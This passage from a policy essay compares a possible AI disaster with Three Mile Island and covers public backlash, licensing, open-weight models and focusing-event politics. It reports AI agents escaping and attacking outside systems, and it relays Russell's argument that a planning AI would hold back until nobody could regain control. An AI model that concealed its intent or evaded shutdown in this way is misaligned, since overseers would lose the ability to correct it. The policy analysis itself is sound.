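Some people worry more about the reaction to an AI accident than about the accident itself. In March 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned in *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* that a single AI disaster could destroy public trust, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had done for nuclear power. The paper cites a statistical association between Three Mile Island and a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. CNAS wanted the government to keep its AI safety staff partly for this reason. Fear of a crackdown can therefore be an argument for some regulation before an accident.

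The 72 percent figure is a weak basis for a forecast because American reactor orders had already collapsed before the accident. Demand and investment in AI, by contrast, are both growing fast. Because an accident would interrupt this growth, it could do more damage to AI than Three Mile Island did to nuclear power, but the growth would also lead more people to resist a long halt.

Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had been privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. Much of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. The companies know Congress won't pass new regulation now, but they want to influence the proposals that politicians will turn to after such an event. OpenAI said that it rehearses a range of scenarios without treating any as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.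 Many insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut AI down. Democrats did win, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but they still can't impose a crackdown on their own. They would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted on the override, they would need 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

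Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes the timing and scope of any law as uncertain because of divided government. A frightened Congress can move fast, as it did in the financial crisis of 2008, but in 1979 the House rejected even a six-month halt on construction permits. Doing too little seems about as great a risk as doing too much.

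Russell told Gilman that the chief executive of one AI company, whom he would not name, did not think governments would act before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell said the executive considered that the best case, because the alternative was something larger and irreversible. The remark comes third-hand and gives the executive a convenient excuse for not acting first, but it fits the behavior of companies that ask for regulation while they continue to compete.

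### Where the comparison with reactors breaks down

The agency could withdraw the payment model because its developer ran every copy. It could not withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the weights. In 2023 Russell proposed that every copy of an open model register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he noted that people can trivially remove the safety training from such models, and a determined user could presumably remove the shutdown code too. In *TI pioneer*, a later interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he thought that nobody could stop software from spreading and that the safeguard would have to be built into the chips.

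Chips are easier to control because few companies can make them, but those already in use have no built-in lock to enforce a license. For some years, a license would therefore cover only models whose weights developers have not released. A user who resented the agency's restrictions could switch to an open model that was nearly as good, and the restrictions might push the most careless users to do so.

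Foreign developers are a related problem. According to Curi, a hacker from China allegedly used AI tools built on DeepSeek and other Chinese models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. The attacker also asked Claude Code, an American product, for help finding places to sell the data. An American license could have covered only the use of Claude Code.

Competition would also make a halt more harmful to the country that imposed it. When the NRC stopped licensing reactors, nobody in Washington worried that France would gain a military or commercial advantage. If Chinese AI developers were six months behind American ones and kept working through an eleven-month American halt, they could finish it five months ahead. This estimate is crude, since American researchers would still make some progress, but politicians would certainly hear it. Russell responds that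 loss of control anywhere endangers everyone, so countries have the same reason to agree on minimum standards as they had to ban ozone-destroying chemicals. The ozone agreement was easier in one respect, because manufacturers could develop substitutes.

The NRC also knew far more about what a safe plant should look like. Its engineers agreed on how a core stays cool, even if they could disagree about valves and pumps, and much of the equipment they ordered after the accident relied on ordinary engineering. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that AI had no comparable template for a safe design. Continuing the analogy, he wrote that existing methods of controlling models' behavior "leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently". Companies have since improved those methods, but the escapes of 2026 still happened. Until someone finds a better method, an AI agency would have to concentrate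 on what models are allowed to access and who monitors them.

Finally, TMI-2 had a containment building, which held in most of the radioactive material after nearly everything else had gone wrong. AI has no safeguard as dependable. Gomez and colleagues suggest judging whether harm is reversible by considering four steps: containing the incident, restoring control, restoring the technical systems, and restoring society to its earlier state. In the payment case, engineers could stop the agent, patch the network, and rebuild the records from clean backups, but they could not make up for a missed dose of medicine or a small shop's bankruptcy.

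Russell told NDTV that an AI system capable of long-term planning would have no reason to cause a disaster that people could survive and respond to, because governments would then shut it down. If it acted at all, it would wait until nobody could regain control. On this view, a regulator might never get an accident like Three Mile Island to learn from in the worst cases. The agents of 2026 were much less careful, since they left thousands of records of what they did. People may therefore see several clumsy incidents before a competent one. But a licensing regime that makes its serious improvements only after disasters would depend on the clumsy incidents coming first.

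### When disasters change the law

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", sudden and harmful events that draw attention to a problem. His *After Disaster* (1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 caused visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over the law on cleaning up spills. The effects of Three Mile Island were harder to see, and the political results were less concrete.

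*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads the case differently, as an accident after which the public successfully demanded legislation. That is hard to reconcile with the votes in Congress. Both chambers rejected a moratorium, though Congress did raise the NRC's maximum fines. Birkland seems more accurate about legislation, but the NRC made most of its changes under powers it already had, so looking only at Congress understates the accident's effect.

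After the payment outage, an existing AI agency could act in the same way and might need few new laws. A country without an agency would need an incident more like the *Exxon Valdez* spill, with obvious damage and a bill that legislators had already been arguing about for years. The outage only partly meets those conditions. Everyone who tried to buy groceries would notice it, but it would not produce images like those of oil-covered birds, and experts might dispute the cause for weeks. Congress has several bills to choose from, but their sponsors still disagree about whether federal law should override state law.

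Interest groups would try to exploit that dispute. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) finds that focusing events can mobilize groups, which often then try to expand or contain the issue. The model's developer would probably say that the network had a software flaw and the retailer had been careless, and both claims would be true. Advocates of licensing would say that the next agent would find another flaw somewhere else. If investigators took seven months to decide how much each explanation mattered, Congress might lose interest before they reported.

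Earlier incidents could help Congress decide faster. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), proposes that governments learn from the accumulated experience of several disasters, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*. If so, the break-ins of 2026 could still influence legislation, even though Congress has not passed a law in response to them. When the payment network went down, members would already know that agents can escape and attack outside systems.
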